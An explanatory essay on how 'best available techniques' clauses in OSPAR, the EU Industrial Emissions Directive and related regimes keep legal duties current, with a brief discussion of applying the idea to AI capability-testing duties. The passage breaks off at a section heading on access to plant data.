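# Best Available Techniques and Best Available Science Clauses, and Whether AI Capability Testing Could Use One

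## How a legal duty can change while its words stay the same

A best available techniques clause, most common in environmental law, requires governments or companies to control pollution by the most effective methods that are proven and affordable at the scale of their industry. The clause does not name the methods. Similarly, a best available science clause requires governments to act on the most reliable current findings. In both cases, the details are in a technical manual or scientific assessment outside the legal text, which experts revise as equipment and knowledge improve. A revision can make the duty stricter without changing the wording of the law. Pollution law has several decades of experience with such clauses, and people drafting duties to test artificial intelligence (AI) models now face a similar problem of keeping legal duties current as methods improve.

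### Effort and outcome

Suppose the operator of a swimming pool promises that the water will be at 28 degrees, and the lifeguard promises to watch over the swimmers. The operator's promise can be checked with a thermometer. If a swimmer drowns, the lifeguard may still have kept hers, depending on where she stood, whether she was looking and how fast she went in. Lawyers call the operator's promise an obligation of result and the lifeguard's an obligation of conduct, meaning a duty to make a required effort.

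Much of international environmental law consists of obligations of conduct. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, drafted articles on hazardous activities with effects across borders. They require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to its neighbours, or at least to minimise the risk. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that this requires best efforts and does not guarantee an outcome. The International Court of Justice held the same in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide and its 2025 climate opinion: a state must use all the means reasonably available to it, but is not obliged to succeed whatever the circumstances.

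Mayer (2018), in *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, argues that governments choose such duties partly out of a real worry that nobody can predict what a specific commitment will cost. Reluctant states did also push for these duties, which may seem easy to escape.

The line between conduct and result is less firm than the swimming pool example suggests. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, a speech to the Commission by one of its members, Oyarzábal (2026) points out that once a rule fixes what effort is due in a given setting, making that effort becomes the result a court looks for. So the more exactly a technical document spells out the effort, the more inspecting someone's conduct resembles checking a measurable result.

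### A standard that moves

Due diligence is the standard of effort that an obligation of conduct demands. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) traces the term to the Treaty of Washington of 1871, which set the rules for an arbitration over Britain's conduct as a neutral in the American Civil War. Tribunals later applied the idea in other fields, including the protection of foreigners and pollution, the latter in a dispute over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States.

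The effort a legal duty requires depends on risk, knowledge and means. A lifeguard has to watch a class of six-year-olds more closely than a club of adult swimmers, and if the pool installs an underwater camera, she has to watch its screen too. International courts reason similarly. In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster draws from the ICJ's climate opinion the rule that the required conduct becomes more demanding as harm becomes more probable and serious, and that new knowledge may raise the standard further. Oyarzábal adds that better technology raises the threshold of what a state ought to have known, so ignorance becomes a weaker excuse over time. Limited means reduce what is required, since a poor state with few inspectors owes its best efforts like any other, but those efforts will amount to less.

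An obligation of conduct therefore changes without needing a technical document, but the people under the duty have no way to find out, before a dispute, what the standard now requires. Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current study of the subject, recalls that by the early 2000s the flexibility of due diligence had given it a reputation as "soft law" that let states do as they saw fit. International courts have since called the standard "stringent" in the climate context, but Ridings observes that they have not explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not.

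Christina Voigt, a law professor, is more confident in her contribution to *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, eds., 2025). In her view, courts have identified enough factors to determine what due diligence requires, including scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, the risk and urgency of harm, and the state's capabilities. She cites the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held in 2024 that the standard "may change over time" because these factors keep evolving. The factors do rule out a good deal of special pleading, but a factory inspector or a ministry writing its budget cannot work out from them how much is enough this year. The Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 formula, that a state must "do the utmost", is no easier to turn into a work plan.

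### Three ways to keep a rule current

Lawmakers who want a more exact duty can write the detail into the law and amend it when the facts change. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, did this in Kigali in October 2016, when they extended the treaty to cover a family of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An amendment makes clear what the new duty is and who agreed to it. But amending is slow, and a treaty amendment of this kind binds only the states that ratify it, so old and new versions of one treaty can be in force at the same time.

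Judges can also give old words a new meaning. The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950 and does not mention the climate, but in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who complained that their government was doing too little about global warming. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, another contributor to the book by Tigre and colleagues, describes the judgment as a dynamic interpretation that the court grounded in the goals of the climate treaties. A court can reinterpret the words only when somebody sues, and the defendant learns the new meaning only after the conduct at issue.

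The remaining method is to point to an outside benchmark, meaning a technical document or body of knowledge that other people maintain. The pool's rulebook might require lifeguards to revive swimmers "in accordance with the current national resuscitation guidelines". A medical body revises those guidelines every few years, so the lifeguard's duty changes with each edition while the rulebook's wording stays the same. She can also look up her duty before anyone gets into trouble, which she could not do if she had only a general duty of care or had to wait for a court's judgment.

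### Static and dynamic reference

A static reference points to one fixed version of a document, while a dynamic reference points to whatever version is current. If the rulebook had named the 2021 edition of the guidelines, the reference would have been static, and the lifeguard would have to keep using the 2021 method after the doctors had abandoned it.

American federal agencies routinely write outside documents into their rules through a procedure called incorporation by reference, which Bremer (2022) describes in a teaching guide. The agency identifies a published document without reprinting it, the Office of the Federal Register approves, and the document becomes binding law. Many of these documents are standards that industry groups wrote for their own use. The reference is static, so it covers only the approved edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency acts again.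 Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, examines the problem of updating and practices that ease it, such as confining standards to appendices and guidance. Wales also has a static default. Under section 26 of *Interpretation and Operation of Welsh Legislation* (2020), a reference in a Welsh Act to a European Union instrument includes changes the EU made before the Act received Royal Assent. A drafter who wants to include later changes must make that clear, usually with the phrase "as amended from time to time".

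This caution exists because if a legal duty follows every new edition of a document, whoever edits the document can change the law, and the editors may be people whom voters did not choose and ministers cannot dismiss. Stark (2018), in *Is the Incorporation of the United States Pharmacopeia ... an Unconstitutional Delegation of Legislative Power?*, examines a definition that Congress adopted in 1906 and kept in 1938. It counts as a "drug" any article listed in the *Pharmacopeia*, a compendium that a private organisation publishes. By adding an entry, that organisation can extend the reach of a federal statute and the jurisdiction of the Food and Drug Administration. Stark argues that Congress had no power to delegate this authority.

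*Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Dorf 2008) takes a more balanced view of cases where one legal system adopts another's law together with its future changes. Dorf finds that the practice is widespread because it saves the work of making law, can produce better rules and helps states solve problems that none can solve alone. It also delegates lawmaking power, and he argues that how much this should trouble a democracy depends on how hard the power is to take back. In a blog post about the article, he gives the example of a newly independent country that fills gaps in its own law with its former ruler's law, including later amendments. The country's parliament can end that arrangement by statute. By contrast, a state that has joined others in giving lawmaking power to an international body usually cannot withdraw it alone, so the democratic loss is greatest in that case.

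Dorf's test is the useful one for environmental treaties because most of them are hard to leave or renegotiate. It also suggests that drafters can soften the objection without going back to static references, either by giving the states bound by the duty a say in each revision or by requiring them to consider the benchmark while leaving them free to depart from it.

Many "best available" clauses name no document, only a quality that the techniques or the science must have. Somebody still has to establish what currently has that quality, and one document may become the accepted answer by habit. Whoever revises that document can then change the legal duty in practice, even though no law gave them that role.

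### Four regimes and four questions

The OSPAR Convention of 1992, through which fifteen governments and the European Union protect the North-East Atlantic, requires its parties to apply best available techniques (BAT) and best environmental practice (BEP). BEP means the most suitable combination of control measures and strategies. An appendix defines both terms and provides that what counts as each will change with technology, economic and social factors, and scientific knowledge.

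The Stockholm Convention of 2001 is a global treaty on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living tissue. It calls for best available techniques (BAT) and best environmental practices (BEP) for pollutants that arise as unwanted by-products, such as dioxins. Its parties jointly adopt guidelines on what these terms involve. Under the treaty, each party "should" take the guidelines into consideration, but no party has to follow them.

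The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large industrial plants to hold permits whose conditions reflect BAT for their sector. Officials, companies and environmental groups exchange information to produce a reference document for each sector. The European Commission then adopts the document's conclusions as a legal decision that permit writers must use.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to aim for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions "in accordance with best available science", but does not say where to find that science. In practice, governments and courts take it from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

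The same four questions apply to each regime:

1. Who writes the benchmark? The delegation objection is weaker where the editors answer to those who bear the duty, though editors of that kind may also have an interest in keeping the duty light.
2. What triggers a revision? It could be a date in the calendar, a vote or a new discovery, and if nothing obliges anyone to revise the document, a dynamic reference slowly turns into a static one.
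3. How strongly does the benchmark bind? A recommendation to consider a document and a duty to stay within its numbers can both rest on the word "best".
4. How does anyone check compliance? An inspector with a measuring instrument, a committee that reads national reports and a judge years after the event will catch different failures.

Duties to test AI models raise the same questions, because test results depend on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers might write better prompts, give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning), or allow it more time and attempts. A model that fails a task under one set-up may succeed under another, so a low score can reflect a weak model or a poor test. A statute that says only that a developer must test its models for dangerous capabilities creates an obligation of conduct, and a developer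 could satisfy its wording with a few hours of simple questions. A statutory list of required methods would soon be out of date, while under a duty of reasonable effort, developer and regulator may learn what was required only after something has gone wrong. An elicitation catalogue, a maintained and dated list of methods with evidence of what each one achieves, might give such a duty a benchmark of the kind that pollution law uses. Its editors would then decide how thoroughly every developer must test, and many of the people best qualified to edit it work for the developers.

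## What "best available techniques" means in the OSPAR Convention

The OSPAR Convention replaced two older treaties, the Oslo Convention of 1972 on dumping from ships and aircraft and the Paris Convention of 1974 on pollution from land. Both used lists. Governments banned the dumping of substances on a "black list" and could license, within strict limits, the dumping of those on a "grey list". Carpenter (2015), in *OSPAR Review of the State of the North Sea*, points out that a newly developed chemical was on neither list. Adding it required an amendment that every party agreed to, and discharges could continue in the meantime. The same was true of moving a substance from the grey list to the black list after research had shown it to be more harmful than people thought.

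By 1990 the commission that ran the Paris Convention had begun to recommend "best available technology" for particular industries, such as steelworks that melt scrap. The OSPAR Convention, signed in 1992 and in force since 1998, turned that practice into a general duty.

### The definition in Appendix 1

OSPAR's *Convention for the Protection of the Marine Environment of the North-East Atlantic* (1992) defines best available techniques as "the latest stage of development (state of the art)" of processes, facilities or methods of operation that indicate "the practical suitability of a particular measure" for limiting discharges, emissions and waste.

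A factory cannot defend old equipment by arguing that most of its competitors still use it, because the definition refers to the "latest stage" of development. But a regulator cannot demand a method that has worked only in a laboratory, because the definition also refers to "practical suitability". "State of the art" here therefore means the most advanced proven stage, not the research frontier, though AI rules do not always use the phrase this way.

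"Techniques" covers both the technology and the way an installation is designed, built, maintained, operated and dismantled, so a paper mill that buys the best filter on the market but never cleans it is not using BAT. Recommendations had "technology" in their titles until 1992 and "techniques" from 1994. The appendix also requires regulators to emphasise non-waste technology where it is available, so a bleaching process that produces no toxic residue ranks above a good filter that catches the residue.

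Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a new filter is BAT for paper mills. The appendix requires it to give "special consideration" to five matters. One is whether comparable processes, facilities or methods "have recently been successfully tried out". A successful trial at one similar mill could meet this test long before the industry adopts the filter. Another is technological advance and change in scientific knowledge, so a finding that the residue is more toxic than chemists believed counts in favour of the filter even if the filter has not changed. The regulator must also consider the nature and volume of the discharges, which may justify requiring more of a large mill with a persistent pollutant than of a small one.

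The remaining two matters are economic feasibility and time limits for installation in new and existing plants. Owners can design a filter into a new mill, but an existing mill may have to shut down for months to fit one. The Paris Commission therefore made separate BAT recommendations for new aluminium smelters in 1994 and for existing ones in 1996.

The appendix leaves unclear whether the filter must be affordable for the industry or for the individual mill, whereas the EU's definition is based on the industrial sector. The difference matters in practice. In a progress report on its measures, OSPAR (2021) describes a party that did not carry out a recommendation on mercury from crematoria. The party thought the equipment uneconomic because its crematoria were so small, a reason the recommendation allowed for.

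The appendix does not weight or rank the five factors, so regulators in two countries could consider all of them carefully and still disagree about whether the same filter qualifies as a best available technique.

Two further paragraphs deal with changes in BAT over time and with cases where BAT is not enough. Paragraph 3 covers the changes. It begins "It therefore follows" because each of the five considerations depends on facts that can change. The wording allows requirements to loosen as well as tighten, although people usually read it as allowing only tightening. If energy prices trebled, for example, a treatment that uses a lot of energy could stop being economically feasible.

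Under paragraph 4, if using BAT does not lead to "environmentally acceptable" results, "additional measures have to be applied". This would be the case if ten mills on one estuary all used the best filters and the shellfish still died. Using BAT is therefore a minimum, and not a complete defence for a state. The paragraph ties an obligation of conduct to an outcome, but only loosely, because the Convention neither defines "environmentally acceptable" nor names anyone to judge it.

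### Best environmental practice

A filter can be fitted to a pipe, but pesticide that washes off thousands of fields has no single outlet to filter. The Convention's annex on land-based pollution therefore requires best available techniques (BAT) for point sources, such as factory outfalls, and best environmental practice (BEP) for both point and diffuse sources.

BEP is a combination of measures, and Appendix 1 sets out a graduated range of nine kinds that governments should at least consider. The range starts with informing the public and users about the consequences of their choices and ends with licensing, with restrictions or a ban. Codes of good practice, compulsory labels, waste collection systems and economic instruments are among the measures in between. For farm pesticides, OSPAR's 2000 recommendation on BEP relied on integrated crop management, which combines several ways of controlling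 pests so that farmers spray less.

In choosing the combination of measures, governments should consider, among other things, the scale of use and whether a less polluting substance could replace the product. If BEP does not produce acceptable results, governments have to apply additional measures, as with BAT, but they also have to redefine BEP. That makes sense because BEP is itself a combination of measures, so adding one changes it.

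### Three grades in German law

OSPAR's formula is one of several that lawmakers use to tie a duty to technical progress. German law regularly uses three, which the Federal Constitutional Court compared in its Kalkar decision of August 1978. The case concerned a fast breeder reactor. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator had taken the precautions against damage that were necessary according to the state of science and technology. A lower court doubted whether parliament could leave so much to such a brief standard.

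The least demanding formula is the "generally accepted rules of technology". To apply it, officials and judges need only find out what most practitioners in the field think. This is quick and predictable, but the law always lags behind the methods the best engineers use, because a new method must first gain general acceptance.

"State of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) moves the standard to the forefront of technical development, so general recognition and proof in practice are no longer decisive on their own. Officials and judges then have to consider the engineers' disagreements and work out for themselves what is necessary, suitable and avoidable, which the court acknowledged is harder.

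The "state of science and technology" standard goes further. It requires an operator to take the precautions that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If those precautions are not yet technically possible, the authority may not grant the permit.

The choice of formula determines whose opinion counts. Practitioners set the accepted rules through what they usually do, while officials establish the state of the art after hearing from engineers who disagree. Under the strictest formula, scientific findings can stop a project even if every engineer involved considers it well built, although the government still has to judge which findings are sound.

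The court upheld the Act. It reasoned that a rigid safety standard fixed in a statute would protect people less than open wording that lets the authorities adapt to new knowledge. It did not require absolute safety, and held that citizens have to live with risks so remote that practical reason excludes them.

OSPAR's formula is closest to the middle German grade. The words "latest stage" place it above accepted practice, but the conditions of practical suitability and economic feasibility keep it well below the strictest formula. Someone must therefore judge between experts, and under OSPAR governments do this partly alone and partly together.

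### How criteria become duties

Appendix 1 lists criteria but names no techniques. Under Article 2(3), when the parties adopt programmes and measures, they must define how BAT and BEP apply, taking the Appendix 1 criteria into account, and then ensure that BAT and BEP are applied "as so defined". This leaves a gap, because a government can only be held to a definition that the parties have written.

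The parties do much of the work of defining best available techniques together in the OSPAR Commission, where each has a representative. Under Article 13, the Commission can adopt decisions or recommendations. It aims for unanimity, but a three-quarters majority is enough if unanimity isn't possible. OSPAR describes such majority votes as rare.

Recommendations are not binding. A decision becomes binding after 200 days if three-quarters of the parties still support it, but only on parties that voted for it and have not given notice within that time that they cannot accept it. A party that abstained or voted against the decision is not bound unless it later accepts it.

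Dorf's worry about lawmaking power that a state cannot take back therefore has little force here, since no government has to accept a new decision. But this also lets the states with the most to change stay out. OSPAR's *List of Decisions, Recommendations and Other Agreements* (2026) gives an example. In 2000 and 2001 the Commission adopted two decisions by three-quarters majority on radioactive discharges, with special emphasis on nuclear reprocessing, the chemical treatment of spent reactor fuel. France and the United Kingdom, which had the large reprocessing plants at La Hague and Sellafield, abstained both times. The list records that Luxembourg, which missed the first vote, later said it could accept that decision, but it records no acceptance by France or the United Kingdom.

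Recommendations can carry more weight than Article 13 suggests. Under the annex on offshore sources, any permit for an oil or gas platform to use or discharge substances that may affect the sea must implement the "relevant applicable" decisions, recommendations and other agreements. A government could argue about what "applicable" means, but it would find it hard to ignore a recommendation entirely when issuing such a permit.

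The criteria can also change, and more easily than the rest of the treaty. An amendment to the main text needs a unanimous vote and then ratification, state by state. Governments added an annex on biodiversity and a new appendix in 1998, which took effect for the first seven parties in August 2000 and for Portugal, the last, in March 2006.

Article 19 lets the Commission amend an existing appendix by a three-quarters vote, without ratification, unless the change is tied to an amendment elsewhere in the treaty. After 200 days the amendment binds every party that has not objected in writing, again provided that three-quarters support it. A state that abstains and then does nothing is bound by an appendix amendment but not by a decision. So it is procedurally easier to bind a reluctant government to a new definition of BAT than to a measure that applies the definition to a factory. The consolidated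 text, which includes changes up to 2007, shows no amendment to Appendix 1.

### Radioactive discharges: one measure over thirty years

In 1991 the Paris Commission adopted Recommendation 91/4, on applying best available technology to radioactive discharges from the nuclear industry. The parties reported on it in seven rounds up to 2019. Guidelines from 2004 set out what the reports should contain.

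OSPAR (2018) replaced it with Recommendation 2018/01. Each party "should" apply BAT and BEP to prevent and eliminate pollution from power plants, reprocessing and fuel fabrication facilities, research reactors, waste treatment and decommissioning. Parties should also take account of other international bodies' recommendations and of scientific assessments of radiation dose and risk. They had to report by the end of 2019 and every six years after that. New guidelines extended the reports to cover BEP as well as BAT. According to OSPAR's *Summary Record* (2022), the Commission amended the recommendation that year to clarify the reporting period.

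The 2018 text lists no techniques and sets no discharge limit, and the later amendment dealt only with reporting. National regulators decide the technical content and revise it plant by plant. OSPAR's *Overview of national statements on the implementation of PARCOM Recommendation 91/4* (2016) found that the parties had written BAT into their legislation, and that the equipment for reducing discharges varied between countries and between installations in the same country. In effect, the benchmark for "best available techniques" differs from state to state.

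Peer review is the check on this freedom. The other parties review each national report before OSPAR publishes it. The reports are awkward to compare because governments choose different years. In the seventh round, Belgium covered 2014 to 2018, France 2012 to 2017 and Germany 2011 to 2016, so all three reports overlap only for 2014 to 2016.

According to OSPAR's 2023 assessment of the state of the sea, the reviewers found that every party was applying BAT in the nuclear sector. It is hard to know how much weight to give this finding, because the reviewers were governments whose own reports would come up for review, and they had no common list of techniques to judge each party against.

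OSPAR also had a target for outcomes. Its strategy aimed to cut discharges enough that, by 2020, the amount they added to the sea above historic levels would be close to zero. OSPAR (2022) announced that it had achieved the strategy's objectives.

*France, discharges* (2022), a page from the British anti-nuclear group CND Salisbury, accuses ministers of quietly moving the 2020 commitment to 2050 at their October 2021 meeting in Cascais, Portugal. It adds that La Hague has the highest radioactive discharges to the sea in Europe and that these are not falling, citing more than 25 years of measurements by ACRO, which runs citizen monitoring.

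This account comes from a campaign group, and OSPAR's is a press release about its own success, so neither is neutral. But a plant that uses the best available techniques can still discharge as much as before if no better technique becomes available and the plant stays as busy. Paragraph 4 of the appendix is meant for that situation, but it cannot help much while the parties and their critics disagree about whether the results are acceptable.

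### Measures that OSPAR set aside

Unlike most of the BAT recommendations that the Paris Commission wrote for particular industries in the 1990s, the nuclear recommendation has stayed in active use.

In 2009 the Commission decided that it no longer needed to review its list of measures every year. Its committees now check the measures in their own fields and tell the Commission, at least every five years, which ones to update or remove. In 2010 the Commission reviewed the whole list and "set aside" many older measures because, according to OSPAR, the parties had already fulfilled them, or national law or the work of other bodies had superseded them. For industrial pollution, the main other body was the EU, whose reference documents covered much of the same material. The Commission set aside at least eleven recommendations with "best available" technology or techniques in their titles, on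 pulp, textiles, pharmaceuticals, organic chemicals, PVC, aluminium and other metals.

OSPAR did not repeal these measures. It keeps them on its list in case governments want to revive reporting, but no longer follows them. A 1994 recommendation on the organic chemical industry therefore still has its 1994 content. The meaning of BAT is supposed to change over time, so anyone who treated the recommendation as its current meaning would be relying on a version that became fixed without a vote.

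OSPAR's legal advisers recommended that, before setting a measure aside, the Commission check that its replacement applied to every party or that national law filled the gap, since not every OSPAR party belongs to the EU. Coverage can also change later. The United Kingdom was an EU member state in 2010 but has since left, and new editions of the EU's documents no longer apply automatically in Great Britain.

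One argument for dropping duplicates was that having two sets of experts describe the best way to run a pulp mill would have cost money, and they might have contradicted each other. Finland had already declined to accept some of the older measures when the OSPAR Convention took effect in 1998, because it considered them outdated and its own law was stricter.

Other measures lapsed with less thought. A 1987 recommendation covered discharges from oil terminals and from the facilities that receive ships' waste. According to the 2021 progress report, the last report under it dates from 1989, and none of the responsible committees had decided whether reporting should resume. The Commission set the recommendation aside in 2026.

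### Does BAT discourage invention?

In *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), the American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart made what has become the standard case against BAT rules. They were writing about United States pollution law and objected partly on grounds of cost. Uniform requirements make every plant do much the same, although some could cut pollution far more cheaply than others. Stricter rules for new plants also penalise investment and help to keep old, dirty ones running.

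Ackerman and Stewart's objection about innovation is the more relevant one here. BAT rules can make firms install controls that already exist, but give them little reason to develop better ones and may discourage them from trying. Under OSPAR's criteria, a mill that pilots a better filter supplies the evidence of a recent successful trial that a regulator needs to require the filter, so the mill's spending on research may lead to a stricter permit. Ackerman and Stewart preferred tradable permits, under which a firm pays for each unit of pollution it emits and can sell permits it does not need, so every further reduction saves or earns it money.

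One reply is that the polluter is often not the inventor. Specialist companies design and sell much pollution-control equipment, and a rule that requires the best equipment creates demand for their products. Even a polluter may gain from a stricter standard if its rivals would find it harder to meet. These incentives depend on regulators noticing the new technique and acting on it, so a company has little reason to develop a better filter for a sector whose BAT description nobody has reviewed since 1994.

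Howard Latin's *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, published the same year, replied that critics were comparing BAT in practice with alternatives in theory. Uniform standards need less information, are easier to enforce and give officials and companies fewer chances to manipulate the outcome. David Driesen's *Is Emissions Trading an Economic Incentive Program?* (1998) also questioned trading's effect on innovation. The firms that find it most expensive to cut pollution have the strongest reason to look for a new method, but trading lets them buy other firms' cheaper reductions instead.

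OSPAR's experience with crematoria gives some support to each side. Mercury from dental fillings escapes through the chimney, and when OSPAR adopted its recommendation in 2003, crematoria commonly had little or no equipment to stop it. Parties reported in 2011 and 2016, and four-fifths of those required to report did so both times. By then they generally accepted that such equipment should be the norm wherever the cost was justified. The recommendation spread existing equipment, which is the catching up that Ackerman and Stewart had in mind. But OSPAR concluded that the measures had significantly reduced the mercury reaching the sea, and a trading scheme would have required measuring the mercury from a great many small chimneys.

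## How the EU writes and revises its industrial reference documents

OSPAR set aside its recommendations on pulp, textiles and aluminium partly because the EU was describing best available techniques (BAT) for the same industries. The EU had a permanent office and a fixed procedure for the work, and its stated aim was to revise each reference document every eight years. Its system applies to about 52,000 industrial sites, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2022).

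### What counts as "best" and "available"

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive, defines BAT as the "most effective and advanced stage" that an industry's processes and working methods have reached, provided that the techniques are suitable in practice as a basis for permit conditions. "Techniques" has the same broad meaning as under OSPAR. The EU amended the directive in 2024.

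The paper mill's new filter is "available" if its developers have brought it to a scale at which the paper industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering both costs and advantages. The test concerns the industry, so one mill's thin profits do not make the filter unavailable. The filter need not be made or used in the EU, as long as the mill can reasonably get hold of it. A filter that only Japanese mills use could therefore set the standard for a Portuguese mill.

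"Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. A filter that catches slightly more dust but doubles a mill's electricity use might not qualify. Since 2024 the definition has expressly included human health and climate protection, so the extra electricity use now weighs more heavily against the filter.

An "emerging technique" is a novel technique that, if commercially developed, could protect people and the environment better than existing BAT, or equally well while saving more money. For example, a filter that works in a pilot plant but that nobody yet sells would be emerging. It would become a candidate for BAT once mills were running it on an industrial scale.

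The EU writes a BAT reference document, or BREF, for each industry. One chapter lists candidate techniques. Each entry should explain how the technique works, what named plants have achieved with it, what it costs, what other environmental harm it causes and where it cannot be used. A separate chapter covers emerging techniques, with an estimate of when each might reach the market. The BAT conclusions state which candidates qualify as BAT. The Commission adopts only these conclusions as a legal decision, and they become the reference for permits. A plant may still use a technique that is not listed if it protects the environment at least as well.

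### The Seville process, step by step

People call the procedure the Seville process, after the city where the European Commission runs it through an office now named the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions (EU-BRITE). The *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* sets out the steps and how long each should take.

The Commission decides which document to write or review after consulting a forum of governments, industry and environmental groups. It must prioritise documents with the most potential to improve protection. EU-BRITE reports that the review of the iron and steel document began in March 2026, fourteen years after the current conclusions, and that more than 80 people met in June to start a new document on battery gigafactories.

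**Forming the working group.** Forum members nominate experts to a technical working group, where they represent governments, companies, environmental groups or the Commission. The rules also encourage the group to invite equipment suppliers, who have a reason to report what their products can do because they gain if those products become the standard. In a review, members first submit "wishes", which list the changes they want and why. A kick-off meeting then settles the scope, the data to collect and who will supply them.

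**Collecting data.** Members have about six months to deliver the information. Much of it comes from questionnaires about individual plants, covering emissions, measurement methods, fuel, load and the techniques in use. Staff from Seville check the answers, ask for missing figures and may visit plants.

The Seville office writes a draft in four to six months, and members then have two or three months to comment. New documents and difficult reviews normally get a second draft.

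At the final meeting, the working group tries to agree on the conclusions, but the rules do not require consensus. A member who still disagrees can have a "split view" recorded in the document under the name of the government or association that holds it. To qualify, the member must have supplied the evidence in time and must give technical, environmental or economic reasons.

**Opinion, vote and publication.** The forum must give its opinion within six months of the final meeting, and the Commission must publish that opinion. A committee of government representatives then votes on the BAT conclusions, and the Commission adopts them and publishes them in the EU's Official Journal. Companies and environmental groups have seats in the forum, but not in the committee. For the foundries document, EU-BRITE (2024) announced the forum's opinion in April 2024, and the conclusions followed in November.

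### How plant measurements become a range

Many BAT conclusions include BAT-associated emission levels (BAT-AELs), the ranges of emissions that plants using the best available techniques achieve in normal operation. Normal operation excludes start-ups and breakdowns. The levels are averages over a stated period, such as a day, under stated conditions.

Suppose twenty brickworks report how much dust is in their waste gas. Eight have no modern filter, so their figures don't measure what BAT achieves. The other twelve use the same type of filter and report daily averages between 2 and 14 milligrams per cubic metre.

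The best-performing plant sets the lower end of the range, which is 2 in this example. The group may exclude that plant, but the document must explain why. For example, the plant's dust emissions might be very low because it uses a process that releases more of another pollutant.

The upper end is more open to argument, because the rules only require the group to consider the range of performance that plants achieve with the technique. Suppose eleven plants are at or below 8 and one is at 14. That plant may have a neglected filter, or it may use an unusually difficult clay. The group cannot tell which from the measurements alone, but the range will end at 8 or 14 depending on the answer. Every other brickworks that emits between those figures has an interest in the outcome.

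The ranges in force can be wide. For dust from sinter plants, which bake fine iron ore into lumps for the blast furnace, the EU's 2012 iron and steel conclusions give a range from less than 1 to 15 milligrams with a bag filter. For existing plants that cannot use a bag filter, the range is from less than 20 to 40 with an advanced electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with an electric charge. The rules allow a "less than" figure where the lower end is hard to define, for example because the readings are close to the lowest level instruments can detect.

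The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups that takes part in the process, objects in *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) to ranges whose upper end is three or more times the lower end. It argues that wide ranges weaken the pressure for strict permits, and that the document should mention unusual plants in a footnote instead of widening the range to include them. For comparison, it cites an American method for categories with more than 30 existing sources, where the minimum standard for those sources cannot be weaker than the average emissions of the best-performing 12%.

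A formula like this would end the argument about the plant at 14, although people could still dispute which plants belong in the category. The case for a range is that plants differ in size, design and product, so a single figure may be easy for some to meet and impossible for others. The Verbände der Keramikindustrie, Germany's ceramics associations, make the opposite complaint to the environmental groups, objecting that the revised Directive moves attention to the lower values of the range, beyond what was conceivable under the old law.

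### Eight years on paper

Since 2010, the Directive has required the exchange of information to "aim at" an eight-year review cycle. In 2024 the EU added a firmer limit of four years on the exchange for any one document.

Most of the documents have missed the eight-year aim. *BAT reference documents*, the official list kept by EU-BRITE, contains 34 finished documents, including two general ones on economics and monitoring. By October 2026, 25 of them were more than eight years old, counting from the date of their conclusions or, if they have none, the date of the document itself. Eleven date from 2009 or earlier. The oldest, on industrial cooling systems, is from December 2001.

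Individual reviews also take much longer than the timetable in the 2012 rules. The table shows the two that most recently reached a final meeting, with times in months after the kick-off.

| Stage | Expected under the 2012 rules | Ceramics (kick-off February 2021) | Surface treatment of metals and plastics (kick-off June 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal draft | 10–12 | 30 | 32 |
| Final meeting | 15–20, or 20–30 with two drafts | 60 | 51 |
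| Final draft | 19–24, or 24–34 with two drafts | 62 | not yet published |

Both reviews took more than four years from kick-off to final meeting, though both began before the limit existed. A change in the law also delayed the ceramics review. ASCER, the Spanish tile makers' association, reported that the first draft, in August 2023, left out the chapter on best available techniques so that the chapter could include the coming Directive's requirements. The missing conclusions appeared in an updated draft in January 2025 (EU-BRITE, 2025).

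The final meeting on ceramics took place from 2 to 6 February 2026. EU-BRITE (2026) reported that over 130 experts attended to finalise the first BAT conclusions under the revised Directive. The zi-online trade article *Navigating the Ceramics Best Available Technique Reference Document Revision* had forecast publication in the first half of 2026, but that autumn the official list still showed the review as under way and the 2007 document as the latest adopted.

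The European Environmental Bureau calculates that an average of 12.2 years passes between the date of the plant data and the date when plants must meet the resulting conclusions. The figure comes from a campaigning organisation, but the age of the documents on the official list makes it plausible. The 12.2 years include the time plants get to comply, so faster drafting would remove only part of the delay.

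The Commission accepted the general complaint in its 2022 impact assessment, which described the Directive as "not dynamic enough". One of the options it examined was a cycle of up to five years, focused on stricter emission levels based on recent innovations. The amended Directive kept the eight-year cycle.

Cost is one argument for a longer cycle. The assessment used central estimates, drawn from a 2020 evaluation of the Directive, that each review costs operators €2 million and public authorities €5 million. Over twenty years, reviewing 30 sectors every five years would take 120 reviews, compared with 75 on an eight-year cycle. The 45 extra reviews would cost about €315 million, or roughly €300 a year for each site covered by the Directive, excluding the cost of new equipment. That does not seem prohibitive. The supply of experts may be a tighter limit, because the Seville office and many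 of the same officials have to work on several documents at once.

Slow data collection also shows more about how a kiln behaves when the clay or the load changes. The European Environmental Bureau suggests using short tests in the chimney, as American regulators do, which generally consist of three one-hour runs. These would be quicker but would show less than a year of records does. A kiln can run for decades, so a standard drawn from old data may still force many owners to improve. AI testing methods change within months, so a benchmark that lagged by even four years would be useless.

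### Who may see the plant data

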